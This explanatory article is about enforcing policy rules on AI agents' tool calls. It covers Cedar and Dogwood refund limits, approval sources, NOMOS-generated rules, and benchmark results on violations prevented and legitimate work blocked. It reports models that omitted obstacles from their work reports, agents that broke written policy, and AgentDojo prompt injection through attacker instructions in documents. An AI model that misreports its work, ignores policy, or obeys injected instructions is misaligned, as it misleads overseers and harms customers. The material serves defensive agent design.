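People who write the rules can still get the logic wrong. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) sets out seven requirements for an imaginary banking agent, including a recent market price before every trade and an adviser's approval for any trade above $25,000. As printed, these two requirements are separate "permit" rules for the same trading tool. AWS's system needs only one matching permit to allow an action, so if both rules were in the same engine, a recent price would be enough to allow a $30,000 trade without approval. Engineers can avoid this by writing each limit as a "forbid"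 rule, which applies whatever the other rules permit.

### No refund above $100 without approval

In simplified notation, the refund rule then looks like this:

```
permit refund
forbid refund when amount > 100
              unless a matching, unused approval exists
```

"Matching" means the approval is for the same customer and amount as the refund. "Unused" means each approval covers one refund, so if a manager approves a $250 refund, a second $250 refund later that day needs a new approval.

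The approval also has to come from a source that the model can't write to. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a checker that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the model writes that the manager has agreed, the checker ignores it. For a refund, the user is the customer, so the user's messages aren't good enough either. The approval should come from a tool that only the manager can operate.

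The table shows what the rule does in several cases, each in a new conversation. The last column shows the results when a second rule is added, which denies an unapproved refund if it would bring the conversation's refund total above $100.

| Case | Rule on single refunds | With a running total |
|---|---|---|
| $80 that the customer is owed | allowed | allowed |
| $250 without approval | denied | denied |
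| $250 with approval | allowed | allowed |
| four refunds of $60 | all allowed, $240 in total | first allowed, others denied |
| $80 that the customer is not owed | allowed | allowed |
| no refund, though the customer is owed $80 | nothing to check | nothing to check |

The four small refunds could happen without any bad intent if a customer returns four items and the model handles them one by one. A plain Cedar rule checks only the current call, so each $60 refund passes. For the same reason, plain Cedar can't check whether someone approved a refund earlier in the conversation.

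In August 2026, AWS added rules that can do both. They are written in Dogwood, an extension of the Cedar language, and their conditions can check whether something happened earlier, how often it happened, and what the amounts add up to. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that rules with such conditions lose the automated analysis that Cedar supports.

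A running total also has to include refunds that are still in progress. Suppose an agent issues three $40 refunds at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed refunds, the total is still zero when the engine checks each one, so all three pass, for $120. If it adds up requested refunds, it denies the third. InfoQ describes the same problem with three $2,000 transfers and a $5,000 limit, where the two versions of the rule differ by one word. Counting requests can be too strict, because a refund that later fails may still count toward the limit.

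The total covers only one *session*, a group of calls that the application labels as belonging together. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new session for each conversation, so the total restarts at zero when a customer comes back later in the day. For a daily budget, it suggests one session per user. AWS's *Temporal policies* states that a rule can look back at most 24 hours, so a monthly limit would have to be built into the refund system.

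Even the exact predicate "amount > 100" depends on the tool's interface. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out that the rule compares the amount in whatever units the tool uses. If the tool counts in cents, a refund of $1.50 arrives as 150 and the rule denies it. If an engineer sets the limit to 10,000 for a tool that counts in cents and an update changes the tool to dollars, the rule allows refunds of up to $10,000.

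The model still handles the cases in the last two rows of the table. It decides whether the customer deserves a refund, and no rule of this form can make it issue one. The guard on the car had the same limitation, because it could enforce STOP but not GO.

### Instructions as patches

A company can also write the refund limit into the model's instructions. This takes minutes and needs no training, and instructions can cover things that code can't check, such as "explain a refusal politely". Like a graft, an instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the old behavior returns if someone deletes the instruction. But no code enforces the limit, so a refund above it goes out if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

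OpenAI used written instructions to patch a fault in its language models in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The model still writes the final report, so the instructions make an honest report more likely but do not guarantee one.

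Part of this could become an enforced rule. The program around the model receives the error when a file is missing, so it could attach a list of failed steps to every report, whatever the model wrote. The user would then always see which steps failed, but checking whether the model described them candidly would again require judging text.

Yu and colleagues used τ²-bench to measure how often an agent breaks written instructions. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, and had the policy in its instructions throughout. Of its calls that changed the airline's records, 66.3% broke the policy, most often because the agent hadn't asked the customer to confirm. This assumes a strict reading of the policy, in which each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes"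 can cover several announced changes, the figure falls to 36.8%.

Stronger models follow instructions better but not perfectly. When Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, their rules blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. The rules may block newer models even less often.

A company can use both the instruction and the rule. Suppose 10,000 customers ask for refunds of more than $100, and a model instructed to get approval fails to do so in 2% of cases. The rule blocks those 200 refunds. Without the instruction, the model might propose thousands of refunds that the rule then blocks, perhaps after the model has told customers they will get them.

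### Violations prevented and work blocked

*NOMOS* turns a written policy into rules for tool calls. A language model proposes the rules, and ordinary code checks them and enforces those that pass. A useful test of such rules also counts the legitimate work they block, just as a test of driving rules counts needless stops at green lights.

| τ²-bench, Gemma 4 26B | Instructions only | With rules |
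|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline: completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Shop: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Shop: completed without a violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The differences in tasks completed on a single attempt could be due to chance. The gains in tasks completed without a violation are statistically significant, although the shop's gain almost disappears if a single "yes" can cover several changes. With the rules, the airline agent made a third as many changes to the records but completed at least as many tasks, because a forbidden change usually leaves the records in a state that counts as failure.

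The rules interfered more with legitimate work in another benchmark, AgentDojo, where some of the documents that an agent reads contain an attacker's instructions. On banking tasks, the rules cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. With no attack present, the agent's success fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks that could also be chance. One rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before, so it blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The rules make the agent nearly useless when its legitimate work involves acting on names and addresses that it finds by reading. This was the case in the worst of the benchmark's four sets of tasks, where the rules lowered the agent's success by 76 points.

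Reddy and colleagues wrote their airline rules by hand. Four of these rules raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the margin of error around that gain almost reaches zero. The researchers also checked every call blocked by these four rules or a fifth candidate against the benchmark's correct solution.

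| Rule | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| don't change basic-economy flights | 18 | 15 |
| don't change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Together the five rules were right 80% of the time, but one was excellent and another was nearly always wrong. The baggage rule caused 40 of the 63 wrong blocks, and removing it raised the number of completed tasks.

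An agent may still fail to find the right call after a rule blocks a wrong one. On one task, the rules blocked the agent repeatedly and it failed all five attempts. Rules also didn't improve results in the shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. A company that controls its own refund tool can build the $100 limit into the tool and may not need a separate rule engine.

*SOCpilot* (2026) found a more favorable balance in a narrower task, checking plans that language models had written for responding to computer security incidents. All the violations in its main run concerned missing approvals, and the checks brought them close to zero without reducing how much of each task the plans covered. The balance also depends on how researchers count false alarms. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts a safe run as a false alarm even if the checker only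 interrupts it with a question. By that standard, a needless request for approval is a false alarm even when the refund then goes through.

Several of the worst rules came from reading a policy too literally. Yu and colleagues' language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. In another trial, a phone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense.

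A simple automatic check can detect the login fault, because the rule blocks the only tools that can satisfy the rule. The payment rule passed every such check. Yu and colleagues found its fault by replaying recordings of successful runs, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. AWS's engine offers a similar precaution for live traffic, a mode that logs each rule's decision without enforcing it.
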